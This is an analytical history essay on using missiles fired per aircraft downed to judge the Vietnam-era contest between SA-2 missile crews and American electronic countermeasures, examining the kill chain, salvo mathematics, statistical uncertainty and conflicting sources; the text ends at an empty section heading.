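# Missiles Fired per Aircraft Downed as a Measure of Who Leads a Countermeasure Contest

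## Missiles, jamming and the ratio between shots and losses

A surface-to-air missile (SAM) is a guided missile fired from the ground or a ship at an aircraft. The Soviet SA-2, developed in the mid-1950s, shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union in 1960 and another over Cuba in 1962. From 1965, North Vietnam fired it at American fighters and bombers. The Americans responded with electronic countermeasures, using jamming, false signals and chaff (metal strips that reflect radar waves) to stop radars from tracking aircraft or guiding missiles. They also changed their flying tactics and attacked the missile sites. The missile crews adapted, and the airmen adapted in turn. A countermeasure contest is a repeated exchange like this, in which each side responds to the other's latest device or tactic.

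It is hard to know who is ahead during a contest between missiles and countermeasures. A pilot who comes home knows that the missile missed, but often not why, and the crew on the ground may not even know that it missed. Since the Vietnam War, analysts have tried to judge who is ahead by dividing the number of surface-to-air missiles (SAMs) fired by the number of aircraft they brought down. When this ratio, called missiles per kill, rises, the average missile has become less dangerous, and analysts usually credit the countermeasures.

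### The shootdown of 24 July 1965

The first American aircraft lost to a missile over North Vietnam was an F-4C Phantom with the call sign Leopard 02. It was flying with three other fighters at 23,000 feet, about 37 nautical miles west of Hanoi, to protect a bombing force from enemy interceptors. At about 8:05 in the morning, an RB-66C carrying radar receivers picked up the signal of an SA-2 battery and radioed a warning. Nalty recounts in *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam* that shortly afterwards another pilot in the flight saw two missiles climbing from below and to the right. The first burst directly beneath Leopard 02, which rolled over and fell into the clouds. Of its two crew, Capt. Richard Keirn spent almost eight years as a prisoner and Capt. Roscoe Fobair died. The other three Phantoms evaded the second missile and reached their base in Thailand, all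 damaged by fragments from the first.

*Coming to Grips With SAM Sites* (Plunkett, 2011) reports that two North Vietnamese battalions had just moved to new sites in the path of the American raids. Each fired two missiles that morning, with Soviet advisers controlling the launches. The ratio for this first engagement is therefore two missiles per kill if one counts the missiles the pilot saw and four if one counts all those the battalions fired.

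### From search radar to fuze

A typical SA-2 site in North Vietnam had six missiles on launchers, a few control and support vans, and two radars, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *SA-2 Surface-to-Air Missile*. To shoot down an aircraft, the crew had to complete a series of steps, each dependent on the last, and the Americans found ways to interfere with nearly all of them.

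The chain began with a search radar, usually a set that Western forces called Spoon Rest, which told the crew where to look with their more precise radar. It could detect aircraft 100 nautical miles away by Nalty's figure (the museum gives 70 miles). The Americans used stand-off jamming against it. An EB-66, a converted light bomber, circled at a distance and transmitted noise on the radar's frequencies to hide the echoes of approaching aircraft. Concentrating the jammer's power in a narrow band hid the echoes thoroughly, but the radar crew could escape the noise by changing frequency. Spreading the power over a wide band prevented that, though the noise might then be too weak to hide anything. Jamming also weakens with distance, and by July 1967 missiles and fighters had pushed the EB-66s so far from Hanoi that they could no longer disrupt the precise radars there, although they could still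 work against the search radars.

The SA-2's own radar, Fan Song, then tracked the target with two trough-shaped antennas. One scanned from side to side to find bearing and range, and the other scanned up and down to find height. The radar kept scanning after it locked on, so the crew could watch other aircraft while following one, but they could fire at only one at a time. According to Nalty, a crew needed about 75 seconds to acquire a target, lock on and launch, and another 30 to 40 seconds to shift to a new target and fire again.

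Most of the American effort went into this step. A jamming pod is a jammer carried under an aircraft for its own protection. Four aircraft with pods, flying in a wide and fairly exact formation, produced a broad patch of noise in which Fan Song could not measure range or find a clean bearing. As an aircraft gets closer to a radar, however, its echo strengthens faster than its jamming, and at 8 to 10 nautical miles from the site Fan Song "burned through" the noise. The noise also weakened in steep turns, when the pod's strongest signal no longer pointed at the ground. The U.S. Navy's ALQ-51 deceived the radar instead, answering its pulses with signals that gave a false position. Chaff deceived radar without electronics, since a cloud of metal strips gives a strong echo of its own. British bombers had used it against German radar in 1943, and the Germans soon learned to switch to wavelengths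 that the strips did not cover. North Vietnamese crews adapted to pods by aiming at the source of the noise and triangulating its range from widely separated radars. This was less accurate, but it let them fire at aircraft they could not properly see.

Some 30 to 40 seconds before firing a missile, Fan Song operators doubled the radar's pulse rate to sharpen the picture. A warning receiver in the cockpit could detect this change, and shortly after launch it could also detect the guidance signal, which meant that a missile was in the air. The missile crews learned to hide the first clue by tracking the Americans with other radars while keeping Fan Song warmed up but silent. They switched it on, already at the higher pulse rate, only when the aircraft were within range.

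A solid-fuel booster pushed the missile, unguided, for about six seconds after launch and then dropped away. From then on, Fan Song tracked the missile by a signal from its beacon, a computer compared its path with the target's, and a separate transmitter sent it corrections. A site could guide up to three missiles at one aircraft. The beacon was a weak point because a crew that could not track its missile could not correct its course. American pods began jamming the beacon in December 1967. Nalty reports that between then and 1 April 1968, North Vietnamese batteries fired nearly 500 missiles at the F-105s that hunted missile sites and downed three, two of which had been jamming the tracking beam instead of the beacon.

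A pilot could also out-turn the missile. As Werrell (2005) explains in *Archie to SAM*, the Soviets had designed the SA-2 to hit high-flying bombers on a steady course, but over North Vietnam its targets were mostly fighters. The missile was about 35 feet long and trailed smoke, so an alert pilot could see it coming on a clear day. The pilot dived towards it, waited until it changed direction to follow, then pulled up as sharply as possible, and the missile could not match the turn. Navy and Air Force pilots had both worked out this manoeuvre by late September 1965. It required nerve and a few seconds' notice, so standing procedures kept aircraft from flying close above a layer of cloud.

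In the last step, about 23 seconds after launch, a command from the ground armed the warhead when the missile was about 1,000 feet from the calculated meeting point. The proximity fuze, a small radar, then set off the warhead near the aircraft.

The fuze was a short-range radar in the missile. The missile only had to pass near its target, because the warhead could destroy an aircraft 150 to 200 feet away. Jamming therefore only had to cause an error of a few hundred feet, which it could do without blinding the crew completely. A missile that passed too wide flew on and self-destructed about a minute after launch, as the second one fired at Leopard flight did.

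Suppression, which means using attacks or threats to make air defences stop firing, whether or not they are destroyed, affected the whole chain at once. Specially equipped American aircraft called Wild Weasels searched for Fan Song's signal and fired the Shrike, a missile that homed on it. A crew could save its radar by switching it off, but any SAM already in flight then lost its guidance. Shrikes seldom hit, and analysts could confirm only one hit from the first 107 that the Air Force launched. Even so, radar crews who used to transmit for 10 or 12 minutes cut this to three minutes or less, and their aim got worse.

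Leopard flight had almost none of this protection on 24 July 1965, when its defence against the missile was a radio call and a hard turn. The Air Force had tried a jamming pod that spring but withdrew it because it could not withstand the strain of fast flight. The improved model reached Thailand only in September 1966.

### Missiles per kill

Suppose that missile crews fire *F* missiles and bring down *K* aircraft with them. Then

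missiles per kill = *F* / *K*

Kill probability is the chance that one missile, once fired, brings down its target. It differs from shot to shot, with range, weather, jamming and the skill of both sides. If the average over all the shots is *p*, the crews should expect about *F* × *p* kills. Putting the actual number of kills in place of the expected one gives *K* ≈ *F* × *p*, and so

*p* ≈ *K* / *F* = 1 / (missiles per kill)

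The ratio is the reciprocal of the average kill probability per missile. Two missiles per kill means a probability of 50 per cent, 35 means 2.9 per cent, and 60 means 1.7 per cent.

The number of missiles fired per kill is the inverse of a missile's chance of a kill, so equal changes in the ratio do not mean equal changes in that chance. A rise from 35 to 60 missiles per kill lowers the chance by 1.2 percentage points, but a rise from 60 to 85 lowers it by only 0.5. Averaging monthly ratios also does not give the ratio for the whole period. If crews fire 100 missiles for ten kills in one month and 100 for a single kill in the next, the monthly ratios are 10 and 100, which average 55, but the ratio for the two months together is 200 divided by 11, or about 18.

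### Rounds per aircraft

Gunners counted rounds fired per aircraft downed long before missiles. British anti-aircraft guns fired 30,000 rounds for every aircraft they claimed at night in September 1940. In October they began to receive radar for aiming, and the figure fell to 11,000, then to 4,087 by January 1941, according to Werrell. The U.S. Navy's *Antiaircraft Action Summary* (1945) has a column for "rounds per bird". Over the whole war, the Navy's five-inch guns fired 654 shells with ordinary fuzes for each aircraft destroyed, compared with 340 with the new proximity fuze.

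Both comparisons attribute a drop in the ratio to a new device, and analysts in Vietnam explained a rise in the same way. No one had expected much of one unguided shell among thousands. But an SA-2 crew had perhaps eighteen missiles to hand and fired each one at a particular aircraft, so it made sense to ask how likely each missile was to succeed.

### The case for the ratio

The best argument for the ratio is that it accounts for how many missiles the defenders fired. By Werrell's count, North Vietnamese launches rose from about 30 a month in the first year to 270 a month between July 1966 and October 1967. If missiles had brought down two aircraft in a month of 30 launches and six in a month of 270, losses would have tripled, and a commander who looked only at losses would conclude that the jamming had failed. But missiles per kill would have risen from 15 to 45, which suggests that the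 jamming was working.

The obvious alternative is the loss rate, which divides aircraft lost to all causes by sorties flown (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). From March to December 1965, 57-mm and lighter guns accounted for 90 per cent of American losses over the North, so the loss rate mostly measured gunfire. Nalty also cites a comparison in which aircraft without pods had four times the loss rate of aircraft with them, but calls it far from conclusive because the targets, the weather, the number of aircraft and the experience of both sides had also varied. Missiles per kill does not remove those differences, but it does exclude losses to guns.

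The ratio is also quick to calculate because it needs only two counts, whereas the Air Force agency that judged the effect of countermeasures relied on intercepted radar signals, which few people were allowed to see. Either side can track it. A missile crew knows how many missiles it has fired, and the airmen know which aircraft failed to return. Each side has to estimate the other count, but SA-2 launches and falling Phantoms were both easy to see in clear weather.

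These advantages made the ratio a natural way to report results. William Rambo, who directed Stanford University's electronics laboratory, told the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board that the North Vietnamese had averaged one kill for every 35 missiles before the Air Force tested its improved pods in the autumn of 1966, and one for every 60 afterwards. Taken at face value, these figures mean that each missile became about two-fifths less likely to down an aircraft. Plunkett ends his account of the American anti-SAM programme with a similar series showing a fall in losses per missile fired, and presents it as the programme's result.

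Readers want such figures to show whether the missile crews or the airmen lead, and whether that lead is growing, shrinking or about to change hands. Rambo's two numbers indicate the change in the lead much more directly than they indicate who leads, since neither 35 nor 60 marks the point at which one side overtakes the other.

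## What can make the ratio rise or fall

The improved jamming pods may well be why Rambo's figure rose from 35 missiles per kill to 60 after they were introduced. But the ratio also rises if fuzes fail more often, if crews fire three missiles at an aircraft instead of one, or if they start shooting at harder targets. When kills are few, it can also rise by chance. Simple mathematics shows how large each of these effects can be.

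### Four stages in one number

Waddell (1961), in *Surface-to-Air Guided Missile Systems*, a handbook from the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University, defines kill probability through an imaginary experiment. A crew fires one missile at one target, again and again, under identical conditions. Kills divided by launches would jump about at first and then settle, and the value on which the fraction settles is the kill probability. For the shot to succeed, the missile has to fly close to the target, the warhead has to go off in the right place, and the explosion has to do enough damage. With the SA-2 it helps to divide the flight into tracking and guidance. Then

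*p* = *p*(track) × *p*(guide) × *p*(fuze) × *p*(destroy)

where each factor is the chance that one stage succeeds, given that the earlier ones did.

In an invented example, the chances of success are 0.40 for tracking, 0.15 for guidance, 0.80 for the fuze and 0.60 for destruction. Their product is 0.029, or about 35 missiles per kill. If jamming cuts the chance of a good track to 0.23, the ratio rises to about 60. The same happens if interference with the missile's beacon cuts guidance to just under 0.09, a bad batch of Soviet fuzes cuts the third factor to 0.47, or tougher aircraft cut the last to 0.35. A drop of a little under a quarter in each of two factors also has this effect. An analyst who has only the ratio therefore cannot tell successful jamming from defective fuzes.

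Counts from the middle of the chain would separate these cases. Let *T* be the number of missiles that crews fired with a sound track, *G* the number of those that passed close enough to do harm, and *D* the number of those whose warheads then burst in time. The ratio is

*F* / *K* = (*F* / *T*) × (*T* / *G*) × (*G* / *D*) × (*D* / *K*)

and a countermeasure against the radar should raise the first fraction while leaving the last alone. Missiles per kill keeps *F* and *K* and discards everything between them.

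In practice the stages also affect one another. A missile that passes wide gives its fuze a weaker echo and its fragments farther to travel, so poor guidance lowers the later factors too. Waddell offers a convenient formula for guidance and damage together. It assumes that the misses scatter evenly around the target, with standard deviation σ in each direction, and that the chance of destroying the aircraft falls off with miss distance *r* as exp(−*r*² / 2*c*²), where *c* describes the reach of the warhead. If everything else works,

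missiles per kill = 1 + (σ / *c*)²

The ratio grows roughly with the square of the guidance error once that error is large. If guidance error were the only reason missiles missed, increasing it by about a third would raise the ratio from 35 to 60.

If the missiles are also aimed at a point a distance *h* from the aircraft, the right-hand side has to be multiplied by exp(*h*² / 2(*c*² + σ²)). Waddell left countermeasures out of the book because the subject was secret, but the formula can include them, since noise jamming should mostly widen the scatter (σ) and deception jamming should mostly shift the aim (*h*). If *c* and σ are both 100 feet and the aim is true, the ratio is two missiles per kill. Noise that doubles the scatter to 200 feet raises the ratio to five, as does a false signal that moves the aim by about 190 feet without changing the scatter. The Air Force's pods used noise and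 the Navy's ALQ-51 used deception, but in this model they could have the same effect on the ratio.

The ratio also depends on how launches and kills are defined. An analyst can count a launch when the operator presses the button or when the missile leaves the launcher. If one missile in ten never leaves, the first choice makes the ratio about 11 per cent higher. American analysts also graded kills, from aircraft that disintegrated at once to aircraft that could still drop their bombs but could not land at their home base. Counting the lower grades raises *K* and lowers the ratio, even though the missiles and the jamming are the same.

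### Salvos and formations

SA-2 crews could fire at five-second intervals at a single radar return, as Nalty describes, and guide up to three missiles at it. All three would be in the air before the crew knew what the first had done. If each missile has the same chance *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* missiles brings the aircraft down is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The crew spends *n* missiles for that chance, so

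missiles per kill = *n* / (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)

Firing an effective missile in salvos raises the ratio noticeably, because some missiles go to aircraft that another missile in the salvo would have downed. If each missile has a 30 per cent chance of downing the aircraft (*p* = 0.3), the ratio is 3.3 for single shots, 3.9 for pairs and 4.6 for threes. But firing three missiles instead of one also raises the chance of downing the aircraft from 30 to 66 per cent, so the crew defends its target better despite the higher ratio.

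Firing small salvos instead of single shots barely raises the ratio when most missiles miss. If each missile has a 2% chance of downing its target, the ratio is 50 for single shots and 51 for salvos of three. For salvo fire alone to raise the ratio from 35 to 60, a crew would have to fire 42 or 43 missiles at each aircraft, but a site had only six on its launchers.

That calculation depends heavily on the word "independently", however, and the missiles in a salvo all rely on one radar. If the radar is following a false echo, all three go to the wrong place. Let *t* be the chance that the track is good, and *q* the chance that one missile kills when it is. The ratio is then

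*n* / (*t* × (1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*))

Firing in salvos raises the ratio even when the average missile performs poorly. With *q* = 0.5, switching from single shots to salvos of three multiplies the ratio by 1.71, from 35 to 60, with no change in the jamming.

Firing missiles in salvos of three can at most triple the ratio, because in the worst case all but one of the missiles in a salvo are wasted. Werrell's yearly figures for the SA-2 over North Vietnam rise nearly sixfold, from almost 18 missiles per kill in 1965 to 107 in 1968, so salvos of that size cannot account for all of the increase.

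Larger salvos are also a doubtful explanation for Rambo's rise, because crews who had mostly fired single missiles would have had to start firing three at a time. Both battalions fired in pairs on the first day, 24 July 1965. On 28 February 1968, according to Smithsonian Magazine, a crewman named Kien tracked a Navy A-6 for 12 miles and launched two missiles, which both missed. Two days of firing do not establish an average, but if pairs were normal from the start, a switch to threes could raise the ratio by at most half, from 35 to about 52.

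The spacing of the aircraft also affects the ratio. Waddell compares the expected kills from a missile fired at a formation with those from the same missile fired at a lone aircraft. When the aircraft fly very close together, one burst can bring down several. At somewhat wider spacing, the radar may shift between aircraft and steer the missile into the gap, so a missile with a small lethal radius does worse than against a lone target. Farther apart still, each aircraft is effectively a lone target. American pilots had to hold a set spacing for the pods to protect them, so spacing and noise changed together, and the ratio reflected their combined effect.

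### Good shots and poor shots

*p* is an average over the shots that crews chose to take, although so far we have treated it as the same for every missile. The SA-2 could reach about 17 nautical miles, had a dead zone within 5 miles of the launcher, and in its early version did not work against aircraft below 3,000 feet. The chance of a kill declines gradually near limits like these, so a crew that accepts worse odds can fire at more aircraft.

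The table uses invented numbers. A good shot has a kill probability of 0.10 and a poor one 0.01, except in the last row, where both probabilities are a fifth higher.

| | Good shots | Poor shots | Expected kills | Missiles per kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crews fire selectively | 100 | 100 | 11 | 18 |
| Crews fire freely | 100 | 900 | 19 | 53 |
| Crews fire freely with a better missile | 100 | 900 | 22.8 | 44 |

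The ratio nearly triples between the first row and the second, although no countermeasure has changed and the airmen should expect to lose eight more aircraft. In the last row, good and poor shots are both deadlier than in the first, yet the ratio is more than twice as high because poor shots have gone from half of the total to nine-tenths of it. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

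The ratio can also improve while the defence shoots down fewer aircraft. If the crews in the first row run short of missiles and give up their poor shots, the ratio improves from 18 to 10, but expected kills drop from 11 to 10. Crews can have sound reasons for taking poor shots, such as spoiling a bombing run. Waddell found no single measure of effectiveness that suited every purpose. For a defence trying to wear down an enemy over repeated raids, he recommended expected kills per raid, and the crews do better on that measure when they fire freely.

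Something similar happened with the SA-7, a heat-seeking missile that a soldier fires from the shoulder. Between 29 April and 1 September 1972, by Werrell's figures, Communist troops fired 351 of them in 221 incidents and downed 17 aeroplanes and nine helicopters. That is 13.5 missiles per kill overall. But they needed only 1.8 missiles for each helicopter and ten for each slow aeroplane, against 135 for the one F-4 Phantom they brought down. (The three groups account for only about 310 of the missiles, if the other 16 aeroplanes were all slow ones, so the breakdown seems to leave some out.)

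The overall figure of 13.5 does not describe the danger to any one type of aircraft. It greatly understates the danger to helicopters and greatly overstates the danger to Phantoms. If the Americans had withdrawn their helicopters and slow aeroplanes and kept flying Phantoms, the ratio would have risen towards 135 even without flares to decoy the missiles.

The ratio can change with the mix of aircraft being fired at, so it is more useful when calculated separately for each type. During the bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972, about 10 per cent of the missiles fired at B-52G bombers hit, compared with 3 per cent of those fired at the older B-52D. Only half of the G models had the upgraded jamming equipment. The same missile crews were shooting at both types in the same campaign, so the gap between 10 and 33 missiles per hit is much better evidence about equipment than a comparison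 across years. A combined figure for all B-52s would have hidden this gap, and would have tended to rise from 21 to 24 December, when the Air Force sent only D models.

### A handful of kills

Waddell's kill probability is the value reached after an unlimited number of launches, but a real war has a limited number. A forum post by Izzy1 in *US Aircraft Losses over Vietnam* lists 194 launches and 11 losses for 1965, and 322 launches and three losses for 1968. These counts exactly match Werrell's ratios for those years, almost 18 and 107. However, a forum post is a weak source, and its counts for 1966 and 1967 do not match Werrell's ratios.

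The 1968 ratio of 107 missiles per aircraft downed is based on three losses. With two losses it would have been 161, and with four it would have been about 80.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is to treat kills as a Poisson count, which suits events that have a small chance of happening on each of many attempts. After three kills, the 95 per cent interval for expected kills from the same missiles under the same conditions runs from 0.62 to 8.8. Dividing the 322 missiles by those limits gives 37 to 520 missiles per kill. The 11 kills of 1965 give a much narrower range of 10 to 35.

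The two ranges do not overlap, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference between 1965 and 1968. But the rise from 57 in 1967 to 107 in 1968 could easily be chance rather than a near doubling of the airmen's advantage. Werrell's 1967 figure is well inside the range for 1968. If missiles had been as dangerous in 1968 as in 1967, missile crews would have expected between five and six kills from 322 launches, and would have scored three or fewer nearly one time in five.

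These ranges are probably too narrow, because the Poisson calculation assumes that kills are independent, but they tend to cluster. One burst can down two aircraft, and one skilled crew or badly planned raid can produce several losses in an afternoon.

It would take about 27 kills at each ratio to confirm that a change like the one Rambo reported, from 35 missiles per kill to 60, is larger than chance would usually produce. That means roughly 950 missiles before the change and 1,600 after it. At 270 launches a month, the second count would take six months, and by then the other side may have changed its tactics again.

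A large enough effect can show up sooner. Once beacon jamming began, North Vietnamese crews downed three site-hunting F-105s with nearly 500 missiles. At the 1967 average, they would have downed eight or nine. The chance of downing three or fewer was about 2.5 per cent, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the 1967 average covers every kind of American aircraft, while these F-105s carried crews whose job was to fight missile sites, so part of the difference may come from the crews rather than the jamming.

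## North Vietnam, 1965 to October 1972

The 1967 average belongs to the best-known series of missiles-per-kill figures. According to Werrell, North Vietnamese crews fired almost 18 missiles for every American aircraft they shot down in 1965, 35 in 1966, 57 in 1967 and 107 in 1968, the year President Johnson stopped the bombing of the North. In the next big campaign, Linebacker I, which ran from May to October 1972, the crews fired 2,750 missiles and shot down 46 aircraft, or one for every 60 missiles. The average missile's chance of a kill thus fell from nearly 6 per cent in 1965 to under 1 per cent in 1968, then rose to 1.7 per cent during Linebacker I.

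The table sets each figure beside the main things each side brought into use at the time.

| Period | Missiles per kill | American changes | North Vietnamese changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 1965 | almost 18 | Evasive dives, stand-off jamming, first Wild Weasels | Ambushes, frequent moves between sites |
| 1966 | 35 | Shrike, faster Wild Weasels, pods on trial from September | Missiles concentrated around Hanoi and Haiphong, shorter radar transmissions |
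| 1967 | 57 | Pods as standard Air Force equipment, beacon jamming from December | Firing at the jamming signal, shifted radar frequencies, optical aiming |
| 1968 | 107 | More beacon jamming, a longer-range anti-radar missile | More missile battalions |
| May–October 1972 | 60 | Corridors of chaff, new jamming aircraft | More missile battalions, about 45 in all |

### Checking the yearly figures

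Werrell's four yearly figures come from *Air Power in Three Wars* (1978), by General William Momyer. Momyer took command of the Seventh Air Force in 1966 and asked for the combat trial of the improved pods. He had a stake in their success, which is a good reason to check his figures against other counts.

A different version of the figures circulates on enthusiast forums. Izzy1's list agrees with Werrell for 1965 and 1968, but it has 1,966 missiles and 31 losses for 1966 (63 missiles per kill), and 3,202 missiles and 96 losses for 1967 (33 per kill). If these counts are right, the ratio nearly halved in the year the Air Force made pods standard, and the usual explanation of the series does not hold.

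Totals for the whole campaign favour Werrell's version. Drawing on Navy and Air Force studies, he reports that by the end of March 1968 American airmen had seen between 5,366 and 6,037 missiles, which had downed between 115 and 128 aircraft. Izzy1's forum figures add up to 5,684 launches, which is within Werrell's range, but 141 losses, which is above it. Dividing Izzy1's launches by Werrell's ratios gives about 56 losses in 1966, 56 in 1967 and 126 overall, which is within the range. Izzy1's launch counts therefore look roughly sound, but the losses for 1966 and 1967 are probably wrong.

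### What else changed between 1965 and 1968

The ratio had already risen from 18 to 35 by the end of 1966, when the Air Force had just begun to use its improved pods, so something else must explain most of that first rise.

One possible explanation is a change in how the North Vietnamese used their missiles. The CIA's *Military Thought (USSR)* (1973) is a translation of a secret 1967 article by Lieutenant-General S. F. Vikhor, a deputy commander of the Soviet Union's air-defence missile troops. Vikhor describes early battalions that moved often, hid and relied on surprise. He credits them with one aircraft downed for every 1.25 missiles, which is far from the American figure. In mid-1966 American aircraft bombed fuel tanks near Hanoi and Haiphong almost unopposed, because more than half of the combat-ready battalions were lying in ambush over 120 kilometres away. The North Vietnamese then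 moved most of their missiles close to the two cities.

The crews there faced large raids by pilots who expected them. Vikhor estimates that missile fire was only about half as effective when four or five aircraft arrived every minute as it was against single aircraft and small groups. Halving each missile's effectiveness doubles the ratio, so a shift from ambushes to mass raids could produce a rise as large as the one from 18 to 35 even without jamming. The estimate comes from battles in 1966 and 1967 and cannot show how many of each year's missiles were fired at dense raids.

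Poor coordination wasted missiles too. Battalion commanders chose their own targets, and in November 1966 six battalions fired 12 missiles at two reconnaissance drones. The first battalion's four missiles had already destroyed both drones, and the other eight flew at falling targets, which raised the ratio for the engagement from two missiles per drone to six.

Evasive flying may also have raised the number of missiles fired per aircraft downed. According to Vikhor, American pilots who received a warning began to manoeuvre within two to eight seconds in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. Diving worked best, because the aircraft either left the missile's reach or came so low that the radar's tracking error grew three to five times. By Waddell's formula, a missile with a scatter of 100 feet and a warhead reach of 100 feet needs two shots per kill. If the scatter grew in proportion to the tracking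 error, a threefold increase would raise that to ten. Missile crews responded by holding their fire until the target was close, so that it had less room to escape.

Stand-off jamming and the Wild Weasels probably contributed less in 1966. In February a missile shot down an EB-66C near the coastal town of Vinh while the aircraft was jamming the missile's guidance radar. Of the 11 two-seat F-105 Wild Weasels that reached Thailand that summer, only four could still fly by mid-August. Both kinds of aircraft could disrupt individual radars at times, but there were few of them and the missile batteries had multiplied.

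Pods are a better explanation for the rise from 35 to 57, although the Air Force introduced them unevenly. Its F-4s at first carried one pod each, and a flight of four lost so much jamming coverage in steep turns that, in Nalty's judgement, it hardly troubled skilled radar crews. By the middle of 1967 technicians had modified the F-4s to carry two. The missile crews were also adapting. In November 1967 they shot down eight aircraft in four days, despite the pods. An investigation found that some Fan Song radars were transmitting on a slightly lower frequency, outside the band the pods were jamming. It also found that pilots had bunched together to tighten their bomb pattern, which made the jamming source easier to aim at. The Air Force retuned the pods and told pilots to spread out. About a seventh of the year's estimated losses to missiles occurred in those four days, which the yearly average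 of 57 does not show.

Crews who aimed optically, a practice Werrell dates to autumn 1967 and Nalty to 1968, were still vulnerable to some jamming. They tracked the aircraft by eye but, as Nalty explains, still had to send guidance commands by radio and receive the missile's beacon. The beacon jamming that began in December 1967 could therefore spoil their shots as well. Werrell notes that optical aiming needed clear weather, but he overstates its effect when he writes that it made American electronic countermeasures useless.

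Nearly all of the 322 missiles in the forum's count for 1968 must date from January to March. From 1 April, American aircraft could bomb only the southern part of North Vietnam, where there were few missiles. Nalty counts perhaps three launches there in April, ten in May, and two single-missile attacks between June and October. January to March was also the cloudy season, when crews would have struggled to aim by eye, so comparing those months with the whole of 1967 mixes the effect of beacon jamming with the effect of the weather. The 1968 figure is also based on only three losses.

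### Linebacker I

Four years later the ratio was 60, almost the same as in 1967. That figure is uncertain because Werrell also gives loss figures that do not match the 46 kills. He reports 111 American combat losses in the campaign, split about equally between guns, fighters and missiles. An equal split would mean 37 missile kills and a ratio of 74. He also reports that missiles downed 20 of the 63 aircraft lost over the North from 10 May to 10 September. If the crews fired at a steady pace throughout the campaign, they launched about 2,000 missiles in those four months, or roughly 100 per kill.

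With a range of 60 to 100, it is hard to say whether the average missile had become more or less dangerous since 1967.

Overall loss rates also do not show which side led. White (2014), in *Rolling Thunder to Linebacker*, calculated that flying became safer, with the Americans losing one aircraft for every 591 sorties in 1967 and one for every 777 in Linebacker I. White was correcting an earlier book by John T. Smith, whose figures showed the risk rising, from one loss per 650 sorties during Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign of 1965 to 1968, to one per 555 in Linebacker I. They may disagree partly because Smith's first figure covers all of Rolling Thunder, while White's covers only its busiest year. White's count is probably the better one because he used recently declassified military records and a list of individual losses. But it includes aircraft lost to every cause, so the improvement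 of about a quarter in the loss rate could have come from better protection against guns or fighters just as easily as from better protection against missiles.

### Werrell's and Nalty's verdicts

Both historians concluded that the Americans came out ahead. Werrell writes that SA-2s became less effective as the war went on and that the airmen gradually increased their advantage. He gives much of the credit to electronic countermeasures, along with anti-radar missiles, guided bombs and weapons that pilots could release from a distance. He also cites an Air Force officer's estimate that electronic countermeasures reduced American losses by 25 per cent and a Navy officer's estimate of 80 per cent. Without countermeasures, losses would have been a third higher by the first estimate and five times as high by the second.

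Nalty writes that radar-controlled missiles and guns had the advantage at first, and that pods, Wild Weasels and stand-off jamming then succeeded in "restoring a balance favorable to the offense". He did not think the contest was ever settled, and his main lesson is that the Air Force had to keep checking whether its countermeasures still worked. He also says that nobody could judge the EB-66, or most other parts of the electronic effort, from missions flown and aircraft lost.

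A rising yearly ratio is consistent with these verdicts but is only weak evidence for them, because so much else changed from year to year. Comparisons within a single year or raid are more useful because more of the circumstances stay the same.

### With and without pods

One of these comparisons happened by accident. On 8 October 1966, during the combat trial of the improved pods, 12 F-105s attacked an oil depot near Hanoi. According to Nalty, a flight of four with the call sign Taksan entered the target area with working pods on only two aircraft. Both pods on the leader's aircraft failed just as it entered the area, and the second aircraft, a last-minute replacement, had no pods.

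The leader met a MiG, then three 85-mm shells punched holes in his aircraft, and then he escaped a missile by diving to within 2,500 feet of the ground. The second pilot also flew through intense radar-aimed gunfire but was not hit. The two pilots with working pods reported only light to moderate fire. A later flight of four, all with pods, flew straight in at 12,000 to 16,000 feet, and none of its pilots saw a missile or a shell burst.

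All of these pilots faced the same defences on the same day, which removes many of the usual doubts. But the account includes only one missile, and the leader's engine had cut out for a time, so he was in trouble and easy to pick out whether or not he was jamming.

The fourfold difference in loss rates covers far more flying, but it compares Air Force losses in one region before and after pods became standard, so Nalty's warning about targets, weather, numbers and experience applies in full. Rambo's figures for roughly the same change, 35 missiles per kill before and 60 after, also imply that each missile became less dangerous by a factor of only 1.7. Losses to missiles per sortie equal missiles fired per sortie divided by missiles per kill, so for those losses to fall fourfold, missile crews would also have had to fire less than half as many missiles at each sortie. Launches were rising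 steeply at the time. Much of the fourfold improvement therefore probably came from an indirect benefit of the pods, which let pilots fly at 10,000 to 17,000 feet, above most of the light and medium flak, and so reduced losses to guns.

### The Air Force and the Navy around Hanoi

The best comparison of the campaign comes from the zone around Hanoi and Haiphong, where both the Air Force and the Navy flew. In 1967 only the Air Force used noise pods there. Werrell reports that in the first nine months of that year, the Air Force's pod-equipped units lost five aircraft in the zone, while the Navy lost about 20.

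He does not say whether the Air Force's five losses and the Navy's 20 were to missiles alone or to all causes, but they were almost certainly to missiles. White counts 321 American aircraft lost in 1967, and it is hard to believe that the Air Force lost only five to all causes in nine months over the most heavily defended part of the country. Werrell also says that missiles caused about 16 per cent of the Air Force's losses in the zone and half of the Navy's. If the five and the 20 were losses to missiles, the two services lost about 31 and 40 aircraft there to all causes, which is much more plausible.

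According to Werrell, missiles caused half of the Air Force's losses in the zone in 1966. That share fell to 16 per cent in 1967, while the Navy's stayed at about half. If the missile crews had become less skilled, or bad weather had hindered them, the Navy's share should have fallen too. The Air Force lost one aircraft to missiles for every one it lost to other causes in 1966, and about one for every five in 1967.

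The comparison does not adjust for sorties, because Werrell gives no counts for the two services in the zone, and the Air Force may have flown more or less than the Navy. Momyer puts the Air Force's run to its Hanoi targets at more than 100 miles of defended airspace, while the Navy's aircraft came in from the sea, so different routes do not obviously explain the result. The pods also let pilots fly higher, which reduced losses to guns and makes the missiles' share of losses look larger. But they forced pilots into a fixed formation that exposed them to MiGs, which makes the missiles' share look smaller.

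Many Navy aircraft carried the ALQ-51 deception jammer, so the figures compare one electronic countermeasure with another. They suggest that noise jamming by formations worked much better in 1967 than deception by single aircraft. They do not show how many aircraft either service would have lost without jamming.

The Air Force was disappointed with the ALQ-51, which it used on a reconnaissance aircraft that usually flew alone. According to Nalty, the North Vietnamese fired so furiously at the false targets that damage to the real aircraft seemed inevitable, and the Air Force switched to noise pods. A deceptive jammer that draws more missiles will usually raise the number of missiles fired per kill, but the airmen still judged this one a failure.

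### Beacon jamming again

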